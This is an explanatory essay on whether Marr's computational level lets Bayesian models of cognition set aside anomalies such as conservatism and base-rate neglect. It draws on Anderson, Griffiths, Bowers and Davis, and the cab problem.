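# Marr's three levels of explanation and whether they let Bayesian models of cognition escape refutation

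## Bayesian models of the mind and Marr's three levels

A Bayesian model of cognition treats a mental task, such as recognising a word or guessing what caused a noise, as a problem of inference under uncertainty. The modeller uses Thomas Bayes's eighteenth-century rule of probability to work out how an ideal reasoner would solve the problem, then checks whether people behave like that reasoner. Often they roughly do, but sometimes they reliably do not. Defenders of the model can then appeal to the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a system that processes information: what it computes and why, by what steps, and in what physical material. They can reply that the Bayesian model belongs to the top level and the misfit arises further down, in the steps or in the brain. Can a theorist always keep the model by blaming a lower level?

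Psychologists have changed their minds about the Bayesian ideal more than once. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), the first Bayesian models of cognition date from the 1950s, and early experimenters concluded that people revise their beliefs in the Bayesian direction but too slowly. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that they could get people to focus on the evidence in front of them and neglect how common each possibility was to begin with. The approach came back in the late 1980s, when Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to explain how people and animals generalise from one object to another. John Anderson then applied it to memory, categorisation and causal learning. Since 2000 researchers have built Bayesian models of word learning, motor control, speech perception and people's intuitions about physics, among other things.

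### Bayes' rule and its parts

The OECS entry has a homely example. Someone looks out of the window on a summer morning and sees grey clouds. Will it rain, or will the day turn out sunny? Take some invented numbers. Sunny days are three times as common as rainy ones, so before anyone looks outside the odds of rain against sun are 1 to 3. Grey clouds appear on 90% of rainy mornings and 15% of sunny ones, which makes them six times as likely if rain is coming. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, multiplies the two ratios:

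P(rain | clouds) / P(sun | clouds) = [P(rain) / P(sun)] × [P(clouds | rain) / P(clouds | sun)]

The bar means "given". One third times six is two, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of rain, which is a probability of two thirds if rain and sun are the only possibilities.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data, here P(rain). The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, P(clouds | rain), so it is a probability of clouds, not of rain. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the data, P(rain | clouds). A third hypothesis might be a nearby forest fire. Smoke greys the sky about as reliably as rain does, so the likelihoods of fire and rain are nearly equal, and rain has the higher posterior because fires are rarer. Textbooks usually give a longer form of the rule, which divides by the sum of prior times likelihood over every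 hypothesis so that the posteriors add up to one. This sum cancels in the ratio of two posteriors.

To derive the best response from a posterior, the modeller also needs a loss function, which states how bad each kind of error is. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked causes 5. If the probability of rain is two thirds, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3, and taking it has an expected loss of 1/3. With these losses, taking it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in six. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore act differently and both be ideal, because one of them minds getting wet more.

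This complicates any test, since nobody can observe a posterior. An experimenter sees only responses, such as a number on a scale, a choice between categories or a prediction. The modeller picks a prior, a likelihood and a loss function, feeds the model the same data participants saw, and compares the ideal response for each case with the responses people gave. In early work the response was often an explicit probability. According to OECS, more recent studies mostly ask simpler questions, such as whether an object belongs to a category or whether one thing causes another. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities like a film's takings or the baking time of a cake. They could compare the predictions with the actual distribution of these quantities, which gave them a prior from outside the experiment.

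When people reliably depart from a Bayesian model's ideal, the finding is an anomaly, and one old, well-studied anomaly is conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reports three experiments in which people revised probability estimates as data came in, usually by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Edwards (2013), *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reissue of a 1968 paper, estimates that people need roughly two to five observations to revise their estimates as much as one observation warrants. Suppose one bag of chips is 70% red and another is 30% red, and a person picks a bag at random, draws four chips with replacement, and gets four reds. Each red multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, so an ideal reasoner would end up about 97% sure that it is. Someone who needs two observations for each one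 the ideal reasoner needs would be only 84% sure, and someone who needs five would be 66% sure.

Phillips and Edwards found that the shortfall did not depend on the prior or grow as data accumulated, but shrank as each observation became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) extended this last result in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, finding that people infer too little from strong evidence and too much from weak evidence, both in abstract experiments and in sports betting markets.

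The OECS entry reports a different anomaly, posterior matching, across a wide range of tasks. An ideal reasoner who wants to be right as often as possible would forecast rain on every morning like the one above. People instead tend to give answers in proportion to their probabilities, which here would mean forecasting rain on two such mornings in three. They would then be right about 56% of the time instead of 67%.

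### Marr's cash register

Marr developed his levels because he was disappointed with the study of single nerve cells. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalls the excitement of the 1950s and 1960s, when physiologists found cells that seemed to detect particular things, such as a small dark object moving in front of a frog. By the 1970s such discoveries had stopped. Even if someone found a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, he writes, we would still not know why it is there or how the brain builds it out of other cells. He concluded that the field lacked an analysis of the task itself.

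Marr's worked example is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the theorist states what the machine computes and why that suits the task. The register computes addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so that 3 and 4 go to 7. Marr explains why it uses addition rather than multiplication by listing what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to the basket should leave the price unchanged. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should leave the shopper's total spending at zero. Marr notes that these conditions provably define addition. Facts about shopping therefore determine the function, without anyone having to examine the machine's workings.

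An algorithmic-level explanation describes the representations and steps that carry out the computation. A cash register, for example, might use Arabic numerals and add from the rightmost digit, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. An implementational-level explanation describes how those steps happen physically, in wheels, wires or transistors.

Anderson (1990), in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, complained that Marr's term for the top level, "computational theory", kept him from seeing the point, because that level concerns the goals of a computation and the actual computing happens below it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that the levels are different kinds of analysis of the same device, not layers of size like organism, organ and cell. Fink and Zednik, in *Meeting in the Dark Room*, sort the levels by question: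 what and why at the top, how in the middle, and where in the brain at the bottom.

Marr thought that the top level mattered most, although experiments reach the lower ones more easily. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Bechtel and Shagrir give the example of a network in the brainstem of cats, monkeys and goldfish. It receives signals that encode how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals that encode where the eyes should be, so mathematically it integrates. One could trace every connection in the network and still not know why it integrates rather than multiplies or factorises. It integrates because the eyes' change of position is the integral of their velocity over time, so a network that computed some other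 function would send them to the wrong place.

A Bayesian model belongs at the top level of this scheme. The "what" is a mapping from data to a posterior or a response, and the "why" is that no other mapping would do better on average, given the prior, the likelihood and the loss function (scholars dispute whether Marr's top level requires any such optimality). Fink and Zednik point out that this commits the modeller to little, since behaviour that matches the ideal solution does not imply that people's brains store probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to them.

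### One computation, many algorithms, many machines

Each level can be realised in more than one way at the level below, which philosophers call multiple realisation. A function such as addition only pairs inputs with outputs. It fixes 12 as the answer to 7 plus 5, but one can reach 12 by counting up five from seven on one's fingers, looking the sum up in a table, or working in binary.

Some of the freedom lies in the choice of representation. Marr's example is the number thirty-seven, which is written 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two are hard, while the reverse is true in binary. Multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals, which Marr thinks is a key reason Roman mathematics lagged behind that of the Arabic cultures. Even with a fixed representation, several procedures may compute the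 same function, differing in speed, in tolerance of small input errors, and in whether they work in parallel or step by step.

An algorithm is a set of steps over symbols, and anything that can hold the symbols and take the steps can run it. A child who adds two numbers from right to left may be following the same algorithm as a supermarket register. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard method that never loses. For McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, the important point is that the higher-level explanation would still account for the behaviour whatever turned out to lie underneath, so it matters little whether anyone builds a second version.

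Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware makes some algorithms easier to run than others. Nerve fibres grow one by one in three dimensions, so a brain can have far more connections per unit than a conventional computer, which favours parallel methods. Errors, in turn, can help identify the algorithm. Two algorithms for one function tend to fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information from them, so the pattern of failures is evidence about which one is in use. Marr and Tomaso Poggio relied on this in their work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human observers persuaded them that the brain does not use their 1976 algorithm but does use something close to their 1979 one, though their computational theory stayed the same.

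Marr also expected some findings to be explained mainly at one level. Physical mechanism largely explains the afterimage from staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two orientations, is harder to assign to one level. Part of the explanation is presumably a neural network with two stable states, but few would accept an account that omitted the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional interpretations.

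### Anderson's six steps

Marr wrote about vision. Anderson, a psychologist who had spent some fifteen years building theories of mental machinery, admits in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* that at first he could not see how the lesson applied to memory or reasoning. Then he noticed an assumption that Marr had left unstated. Studying a problem illuminates the visual system only if vision does solve that problem, if the problem has more or less one best solution, and if something forced the visual system to adopt it. Make the same assumption about thought, and one can try to predict behaviour by looking at the world outside the head. Anderson called the method rational analysis. The book made it well known in 1990, but Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, had already set out its six steps:

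1. Goal: state precisely what the cognitive system is trying to achieve.
2. Environment: build a formal model of the surroundings to which the system has adapted.
3. Limits: assume as little as possible about the costs of computing.
4. Optimal behaviour: derive the best behaviour, given steps 1 to 3.
5. Test: compare the derived behaviour with the experimental findings.
6. Revise: if the predictions miss, go round again.

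Human memory was Anderson's showpiece, an unlikely choice given its poor reputation. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, go through his analysis step by step. The goal of memory is to make each item available to the degree that the person is likely to need it. That likelihood falls with time. A reader who met a fact about Iraq one sentence ago may well need it in the next sentence, and one who met it days ago probably will not. Anderson could not follow people around and record which facts they needed, so he borrowed a mathematical model of library lending, in which books differ in popularity, lose popularity with age, and go out at random intervals. He assumed a modest processing limit, in which the system examines memories one by one and each examination takes a fixed amount of effort.

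Step 4 has the same structure as the umbrella problem. The ideal system searches the most likely memories first and stops once pG < C, where p is the probability that the next memory is the one it needs, G the gain from retrieving it and C the cost of looking. Anderson's own version balances two errors, missing a memory that the person wanted and retrieving one that they did not. The probability p comes from Bayes' rule in odds form. The prior odds depend on how often and how recently the person has used the memory, and each cue in the present situation multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. For step 5, the library model predicts that the need for a memory falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, along a power function, and human forgetting follows much the same curve. To check the model's assumptions about the environment, Anderson and Lael Schooler later counted how words recur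 in *New York Times* headlines and found statistics similar to those in the model, as the OECS entry on rational analysis reports.

Step 3 has since grown into a separate approach, resource-rational analysis, which defines the ideal as the best use of limited time, memory and computation. Step 6 has had less attention. Its entire instruction, in Anderson's words, is "If predictions are off, iterate". It sets no limit on the number of rounds and lets the theorist choose whether to change the goal, the environment or the computational limits. The optimality assumption stays in place, because each round derives a new optimum from the changed premises.

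Anderson nevertheless thought that optimality could be tested. He called it the principle of rationality and described it as an empirical hypothesis that should be judged by how well the theories built on it predict. He declined to rest it on evolution, because evolution often fails to optimise. He also thought that the assumptions in steps 1 to 3 could be checked independently, because they are mostly about the world rather than the mind.

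### Idealisations

Every model of this kind contains idealisations, deliberate simplifications that leave out or distort something the modeller knows is there. Anderson's memory model treats the cues in a situation as independent. He uses this assumption to approximate what a rational system would do, without claiming that the cues are independent or that people act as if they were. The best-known example in the study of mind is Noam Chomsky's ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and never gets distracted, forgets the start of a sentence or misspeaks. Chomsky knew that real speech is full of false starts, but he wanted to describe the knowledge behind it, and Marr counted the resulting grammar as a theory at the computational level.

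McClamrock uses the example of an adding machine to ask how far behaviour can stray from a simplification before the simplification stops being fair. A device that makes overflow errors only on astronomically large numbers is an adder for any purpose one could have, but one that makes them on anything above 7 probably is not, even though it too agrees with addition over some range. He requires at least that the ideal match the real behaviour within some normal range of working conditions, and he suspects that no general rule fixes how close the match has to be.

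## How the computational level is used to set anomalies aside

Conservatism looks like trouble for a Bayesian model of belief revision. After four red chips the ideal reasoner is about 97% sure which bag they came from, and real people are reliably less sure. A defender can accept this finding in full and still keep the model, by arguing like this:

1. The modeller claims only what people compute and why that suits the task.
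2. The anomaly concerns how people carry out the computation.
3. Findings about how people carry out a computation have no bearing on what they compute or why.
4. Therefore the anomaly has no bearing on the model.

Defenders seldom state premise 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Premise 2 is clearly true of some findings. How many seconds people take to choose a bag, and which brain areas are active while they choose, are facts about the process. Conservatism is harder to classify. The "what" in a Bayesian model is a mapping from data to responses, and conservatism is a finding about responses. At face value, it shows that people compute a different mapping from the ideal one. To treat conservatism as a fact about the process instead, a defender has to add that people are in some sense computing the ideal mapping and that something in the process distorts the result. Much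 of the dispute is about what could justify this addition.

### Birds, wings and aerodynamics

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) gave the defence at length in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, a reply to Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, who had called many Bayesian models "just-so stories" built around the data after the fact. Griffiths and colleagues first argue that modellers can compare people with an ideal solution without believing that people compute it, since people usually couldn't. Humans, for example, have about 1,000 olfactory receptors and recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, and exact inference from an arbitrary pattern of receptor activity would take far too much computation. They conclude that when behaviour resembles the ideal, people probably use some approximate method, and that the resemblance may explain why people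 act as they do.

They call this a teleological explanation, one that explains a thing by its function, whereas a mechanistic explanation uses its parts and processes. Such an explanation can work even if evolution never aimed at Bayesian calculation, because the function shows why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another. Since the optimal solution follows from the problem, they hold that a Bayesian model consists entirely of claims about which problem people are solving.

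Griffiths and colleagues' main illustration extends Marr's comparison with flight. A physicist models a bird's flight with aerodynamics, and a biologist models it with the muscles and bones of the wing. Both models predict how birds fly, but if the biologist's predictions are more accurate, that is no reason to discard the aerodynamic model. In the same way, they argue, a Bayesian model and a model of cognitive processes can both be right. The physicist should compare the aerodynamic model with other functional analyses, and the biologist should compare the wing model with other mechanisms.

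The analogy helps show what a functional explanation adds. Many network models of reading include a logarithm of word frequency because the logarithm fits the data. In Dennis Norris's Bayesian reader, a model of word recognition, frequency matters because a common word has a higher prior probability of being the one on the page. Griffiths and colleagues seem right to say that even if scientists one day knew every process behind human behaviour, they would still want to know why people have those processes and not others.

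But aerodynamics has a great deal of independent support from tests in wind tunnels and on aircraft, so when a bird flies in an unexpected way, it makes sense to look for the reason in the bird. A modeller's claim about which problem people are solving often rests mainly on the behaviour the model is meant to explain. In that case the modeller has much less reason to trust the ideal when behaviour departs from it.

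Bayesian modellers also do not always keep the two kinds of model apart. Griffiths and colleagues say that comparisons with process models are in practice "extremely common", and list several, including a study of visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian ones. They use these examples to answer, fairly, the complaint that Bayesians never compare their models with others. However, if beating a process model counts in favour of a Bayesian model, losing to one has to count against it.

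### How much misfit to expect

In a footnote, Griffiths and colleagues add that a correct mechanistic model should fit the data better than a correct functional one. The functional model leaves out the mechanism's limits, so it cannot capture the departures from the ideal that those limits cause. Some misfit is therefore to be expected even when the functional model is correct.

A hypothetical example shows how much blaming misfits on the mechanism can protect a computational-level model. Suppose a psychologist gives even odds that a certain ideal correctly describes the function, and that an experiment would match the ideal 60% of the time if it is correct and 10% of the time if it is wrong. A match multiplies the odds by 6 and raises her confidence to 86%, while a misfit multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 and lowers it to 31%. Now suppose the mechanism distorts behaviour so much that a correct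 ideal would match only 30% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. A match still raises her confidence to 86%, but a misfit lowers it only to 42%.

So the footnote is correct, and expecting misfits does make each one less damaging, but misfits still count against the model. If one result of a test would raise the probability of a hypothesis, the opposite result must lower it, by the same rule of probability that the models use. Modellers want to count matches as evidence for their models, so they must also count misfits as evidence against them.

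The footnote also doesn't specify which misfits to expect. A limit on memory or time should distort responses in a particular direction, which a theorist who knows the limit can work out. But a theorist who knows only that limits exist can cite them to explain any misfit.

### The quarrel over "Bayesian Fundamentalism"

Matt Jones and Bradley Love had raised the question of levels a year earlier in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), which appeared with commentaries from other researchers. They used "Bayesian Fundamentalism" for work that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to psychological or neural processes. They compared it with behaviourism, an earlier movement that also set mechanisms aside, and recommended a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that would combine rational analysis with facts about mechanism.

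Their complaint most relevant to the argument from levels concerns bookkeeping. Bayes' rule itself is simple, they point out, and the strong assumptions in a model tend to sit in its set of hypotheses or in the algorithm that the modeller uses to approximate the answer. Modellers often fail to separate the assumptions they mean as psychology from those that merely get the program to run. Premise 1 is then hard to assess, because readers do not know what the modeller claims. (Another commentary, *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless theorists restrict the priors, likelihoods and losses. That is a separate charge, about flexibility.)

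In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and four other prominent Bayesians reply that no one holds the view being criticized. They grant that the criticisms would be a necessary corrective if anyone were a fundamentalist, but write that Bayesian cognitive science is "deeply concerned with characterizing algorithms and representations" and ultimately with neural circuits. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) makes the milder point that research on processes builds on the abstract analysis and would often be impossible without it. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011) also denies that Bayesian models reject mechanism, but adds that computational-level models should meet the same empirical standards as any others.

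In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) note that some commentators claimed in their replies both that all Bayesian models are grounded in mechanism and that critics should evaluate them only at the computational level. Jones and Love call this a "contradictory stance" that makes it hard to judge what a model contributes.

The two claims can both be true. Every behaviour has some mechanism, so a modeller can believe that a mechanism exists, say nothing about it, and ask critics to judge only the function. But this is a very weak sense of grounding, since a model of the tides is grounded in the same way. If grounding means that the model restricts which mechanisms people could have, then evidence about mechanisms can contradict the model, and premise 1 is false of it. A modeller can choose either sense, but cannot use the stronger one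 to defend the work as psychology and then switch to the weaker one when an anomaly turns up.

### What the published papers claim

Modellers' own writing partly shows whether they restrict themselves to "what" and "why". Griffiths and colleagues say that few, if any, Bayesians think the mind uses Bayesian algorithms, at least as Bowers and Davis define them, with stored probability distributions that the mind multiplies together. They also say that modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. They name one exception, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study of everyday predictions, and agree that a claim of optimality needs constraints as strong as that study's measured priors.

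In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) replied by quoting Norris, who had written that his model's results "follow entirely from the assumption that human readers approximate optimal Bayesian decision makers". They argue that this assumption was much more central to his theory than the particular problem he attributed to readers. To model how people tell words from non-words, he assumed that they store "virtual nonwords" in memory for comparison, but a later version of the model used a different method. He took word frequency as the prior but allowed for other factors, such as the age at which people learn a word, if they were needed to fit the data. Only the claim that reading is near-optimal stayed the same throughout.

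This is awkward for the view that a Bayesian model is a set of claims about the problem. If the details of the problem can change between versions while optimality stays, then optimality looks like the main claim, and departures from the optimum look directly relevant to it. Bowers and Davis find the same pattern in a well-known model of motion perception by Yair Weiss and colleagues. The modellers added a function that converts the contrast of a stimulus into perceived contrast, which brought the model closer to human performance, but they gave the addition little emphasis and titled the paper "Motion illusions as optimal percepts".

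On processes, Bowers and Davis quote a 2011 review in which Tenenbaum, Griffiths and others present Bayesian models as answers to "how" questions, such as how knowledge guides learning. The reviewers also write that people's algorithms and brains can at best approximate Bayesian inference, as AI systems built on Bayesian methods do. Such systems typically estimate priors and likelihoods and multiply them for at least some hypotheses, which is close to what Griffiths and colleagues say few Bayesians believe the mind does. Bowers and Davis also quote Anderson, who wrote in 1990 that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside". His statement sounds like the fundamentalism that Chater and colleagues called imaginary.

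A few quotations cannot establish what most modellers think, and authors sometimes write loosely. But the defence applies to each model separately. If Norris claims that readers are near-optimal, evidence that they are not counts against his claim, whatever other Bayesians believe. Bowers and Davis also suspect that the modest position, stated plainly, would have caused far less excitement. They think psychologists and neuroscientists paid attention because of striking claims that people come close to optimal in everything from vision to motor control.

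They have doubts about the modest position as well. If the underlying algorithm is not Bayesian, they ask, what does a detailed Bayesian solution add to an ordinary model of an adaptive process? Both kinds of model make use of past experience, so their predictions will be similar, and where they differ in detail, people differ in detail from the optimum too. A match also gives only weak support to a particular prior and likelihood, since others would probably have matched as well. Bowers and Davis would be impressed by a Bayesian model that identified a counterintuitive solution or predicted something that existing process models missed, which they think happens rarely. (A related debate concerns whether Bayesian models are only tools for describing behaviour or true accounts of mental states.)

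### What Marr meant by "why"

Defenders of Bayesian models usually cite Marr when they separate a model from the underlying process, so it matters whether his computational level allows a theorist to set aside data that don't fit the model. Commentators disagree about what that level contains. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, some think it merely states the phenomenon, which the lower levels then explain. Others treat it as an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. Three further readings differ over Marr's question of why a system computes what it does, and they support the defence to different degrees.

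Marr does write that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense", and he compares his theories to Chomsky's account of what an ideal speaker knows. Readers who emphasise these passages take the top level to describe an idealised competence and the lower levels to describe actual performance. This reading favours the defence most. Linguists do not give up a grammar just because tired speakers leave sentences unfinished, so perhaps psychologists should not give up Bayes' rule just because people revise their beliefs slowly. However, this conservatism consistently shifts responses in the same direction, unlike slips of the tongue, which vary from one occasion to the next, so it could easily be part of the competence.

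Bechtel and Shagrir also see a difference between Marr and the Bayesians even where both talk about optimality. Marr's theories describe the function that the system actually computes, allowing for some idealisation. Bayesian models describe the function that it *should* compute, on the assumption that the real system comes close. If they are right, someone who defends a Bayesian model by saying that it concerns only "what is computed" is using Marr's phrase to make a different kind of claim. For conservatism, a theory of Marr's kind would have to describe the function that takes four red chips as input and gives 84% as output.

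Bechtel and Shagrir take the "why" to be about how the function fits the world. In their example, Marr's theory of edge detection, the early visual system computes a second derivative of the image and marks where it crosses zero, which is where brightness changes fastest. Sharp changes in reflected light often lie along the edges of objects, which is why a function that involves differentiation suits the task and factorising numbers would not. On this reading, the theorist does not have to show that no better edge-finder is possible.

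On this reading, a system can depart from an optimum without threatening the "why", which requires only that the function suit the task. This gives the defender limited help, because suitability does not single out the Bayesian optimum. Many functions that fall short of it might suit the task well enough, and the function people actually compute may be one of them. If so, that function is a better candidate for Marr's top level than an ideal that people do not match.

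The philosopher Frances Egan's reading leaves the defender of a Bayesian model the least room to set anomalies aside. As Bechtel and Shagrir describe her view, a computational theory mainly specifies the mathematical function the system computes. If people's responses reliably differ from that function, the theorist has specified the wrong one. The defender can then only call the difference a fair simplification. That again raises the question of how large an error a machine can make and still count as an adder, as in McClamrock's example.

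The best precedent for this defence is Marr's own work. When he and Poggio gave up their 1976 account of how the brain does stereo vision, they kept the computational theory, as the argument from levels requires. But they also had a second algorithm that agreed better with human vision, so the precedent does not yet support defenders who attribute an anomaly to the process without proposing a specific process.

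### Can the top level stand alone?

In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, Cooper and Peebles (2015) build on an objection Franks made in 1995 to argue that a competence theory cannot be tested without a theory of performance. Any of its predictions might fail because of performance factors such as forgetting, so on its own it predicts very little. It is not falsifiable in Karl Popper's sense, which requires a scientific theory to rule out some possible observations. Griffiths and colleagues answer a similar charge by saying that only models can be falsified, not general frameworks, but Franks's objection applies to individual models as well.

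Cooper and Peebles illustrate the problem with an experiment on medical diagnosis that Cooper had run with two colleagues. Participants saw virtual patients and could ask whether each one had a symptom, such as a headache, before naming a disease. At first they could only guess, but they learned from feedback which symptoms went with which diseases. The experimenters encouraged them to ask as few questions as possible, so they did best by asking about the most informative symptoms and adjusting their questions as the answers came in.

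The researchers then simulated this behaviour with three kinds of model. One was Bayesian, one learned associations between symptoms and diseases, and one tested hypotheses. All three reproduced the main effects, once each had suitable extra assumptions:

| Model | Assumptions that made it fit |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Each symptom starts with a probability below one half given each disease, and questions favour confirming evidence |
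| Associationist | Symptoms and diseases start with strong negative associations, and there is a little noise on every trial |
| Hypothesis-testing | The learner looks for confirmation, and the contents of working memory fade with time |

This is only one task, and other data might have distinguished the models. But it shows how the argument from levels can weaken the case for Bayesian models. If Bayesians may explain a departure from their predictions by adding performance factors, so may everyone else, and a good fit is no longer a reason to prefer the Bayesian account. Cooper and Peebles raise this problem for a 2007 study of word learning by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum, who said they did not aim to describe precise psychological processes but still argued strongly against associationist and hypothesis-testing accounts. Cooper and Peebles think this argument fails once the rival models also include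 performance factors.

Response times could help distinguish between Bayesian models of cognition, but a model that describes only the function being computed makes no predictions about response times. Evidence about the process therefore cannot support such a model any more than it can refute it.

Cooper and Peebles also think that Bayesians apply Marr's top level to the wrong thing. Marr gave a computational theory for each component of vision, not for the whole person. For example, he took the retina to compute a second derivative of the image and its rate of change over time. These components form something like a chain, connected at one end to the visible world, and each has its own job. Reasoning and word learning probably depend on interactions among memory, attention and goals, so it is unclear what the function should be assigned to. Cooper and Peebles suggest treating "what" and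 "why" as separate questions where possible, because answers to the "why" are usually more speculative.

José Luis Bermúdez argued that Marr's scheme suits modular systems, which have one clear job and take in a limited range of information, but does not extend to the rest of the mind. Jurjako (2025) rejects this restriction in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* He argues that scientists already have computational models of higher, non-modular abilities that fit the scheme, and that the theory of active inference can assign a function to the mind as a whole. If he is right, a Bayesian can work at Marr's computational level on the whole person. But a function for the whole mind would have to be very general, and defending a particular model requires knowing what people are doing in a particular experiment.

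The perception researcher Barton Anderson, a different person from the Anderson of rational analysis, rejects the computational level altogether. In *The myth of computational level theory and the vacuity of rational analysis* (2011), he calls it a fiction that comes from an inappropriate programming metaphor. The metaphor fits a cash register, because its designers decide that it should add before anyone builds it, but nobody wrote a specification for the brain. If the computational level is a fiction, defenders cannot protect a model from refutation by placing it there, because there is nothing at that level for the model to be right about.

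Anderson's objection goes too far in some cases. The network that controls eye movements has no designer, but the physical relation between eye velocity and eye position determines what it has to compute. The objection is stronger when the only evidence for a goal is that the modeller's equations need one. In a laboratory task with coloured chips, participants may be trying to report an exact probability, give a sensible-looking number or finish quickly, and the physical world does not determine which.

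### Findings that count against a top-level claim

Premise 1 is that the modeller claims only what people compute and why. It is true of a model if its author would accept any process that produced the same responses. A modeller who would be disappointed to learn that people answer from a memorised table is also making a claim about how people compute their answers, and so is one who says that the brain represents probabilities.

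Premise 2, that the anomaly concerns how people compute, needs evidence besides the anomaly. A defender should be able to name a process that computes the ideal function under some conditions and errs in the observed direction under others. It also helps if changing the process changes the error. If the departure stays the same size when people have as much time and help as the supposed process needs, it is probably part of the function they compute.

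Premise 3, that findings about the process have no bearing on the function, is false as a general rule. Suppose an experimenter writes the prior odds on one side of a screen, tracks people's eyes, and finds that they never look there. This finding is about the process, but it bears on the function, because people who never see the odds cannot be computing a function that depends on them. The premise is safer for findings that only distinguish between procedures for the same function, such as whether someone adds on paper or on their fingers.

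Several kinds of evidence can count against a Bayesian model even if the modeller claims nothing about the process. If the ideal response depends on the prior and people respond identically whatever the prior is, they are not computing the ideal or anything near it. The modeller may also be wrong about the problem, because real frequencies differ from the assumed ones or because people have a different goal. Such evidence counts directly against the model, since Griffiths and colleagues place the whole content of a Bayesian model in its claims about the problem. A different function may also predict the responses better, and this comparison is made entirely at the computational level, where Griffiths and colleagues agree that models compete.

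Conservatism shows how this last test might go. Someone who needs two observations to move as far as one observation warrants behaves as if computing

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^½

where the ideal has no exponent. After four reds at 7/3 each, the formula gives odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. As a description of what such a person computes, it is better than Bayes' rule and makes no mention of memory, neurons or steps. A Bayesian could still argue that the missing half of the evidence disappears somewhere in the process. But an exponent of one half, like any fixed exponent between zero and one, always makes people move too little, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people move too much when the evidence is weak. So the rival function fails too, and anyone who wants to blame the process has to find one that makes people too cautious with strong evidence and too bold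 with weak evidence.

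## Changing the priors, the likelihoods or the problem

A defender of a Bayesian model can also answer an anomaly without mentioning processes. The ideal response follows from a prior, a likelihood, a loss function and an assumption about what people are trying to do. If people's responses differ from the ideal, the modeller can change one of these and derive a new ideal that fits, as Anderson encourages in his sixth step. The modeller keeps Bayes' rule, still counts people as rational, and stays at the computational level. This revision is sometimes correct, because modellers make mistakes about what people believe and want, but it can also rescue a model that is wrong.

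### The cab problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this problem famous. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. The Green company owns 85% of the city's cabs and the Blue company owns 15%. A witness says the cab was Blue. A court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that they correctly identify each colour 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

The prior odds of Blue against Green are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "Blue" when the cab is Blue as when it is Green (80% against 20%), so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of 0.41 that the cab is Blue. People typically answer 0.80, apparently repeating the witness's reliability and ignoring how rare Blue cabs are.

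A Bayesian can explain this answer in at least two ways. Perhaps people think that the companies' shares of the city's cabs are a poor guide to which company's drivers hit pedestrians and flee. They would then start from a prior of 0.5, which makes the ideal answer exactly 0.80. Or perhaps they accept the 15% but trust the witness more than the court's figure warrants. To reach 0.80 from the stated prior, they need a likelihood ratio of about 22.7 rather than 4, which corresponds to a witness who is right about 96% of the time. Both explanations fit perfectly because a single answer fixes only the product of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio.

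A second condition can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the witness is right only 60% of the time, so the stated likelihood ratio is 1.5. Someone with even prior odds should now answer 0.60. The other explanation makes no prediction until the modeller specifies how people inflate likelihood ratios in general. One simple proposal is that they raise every ratio to the same power, as in the formula for conservatism in the previous section but with an exponent above one. Turning 4 into 22.7 takes an exponent of about 2.25, which turns 1.5 into about 2.5. With prior odds of 15/85, the answer is then about 0.31, compared with 0.21 if Bayes' rule is applied to the stated numbers. The two explanations therefore agree on the original problem but differ by almost 30 percentage points on the new one.

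The extra rule makes the test possible. Without it, a modeller could pick a new likelihood ratio for each witness and fit 0.60, 0.31 or any other value.

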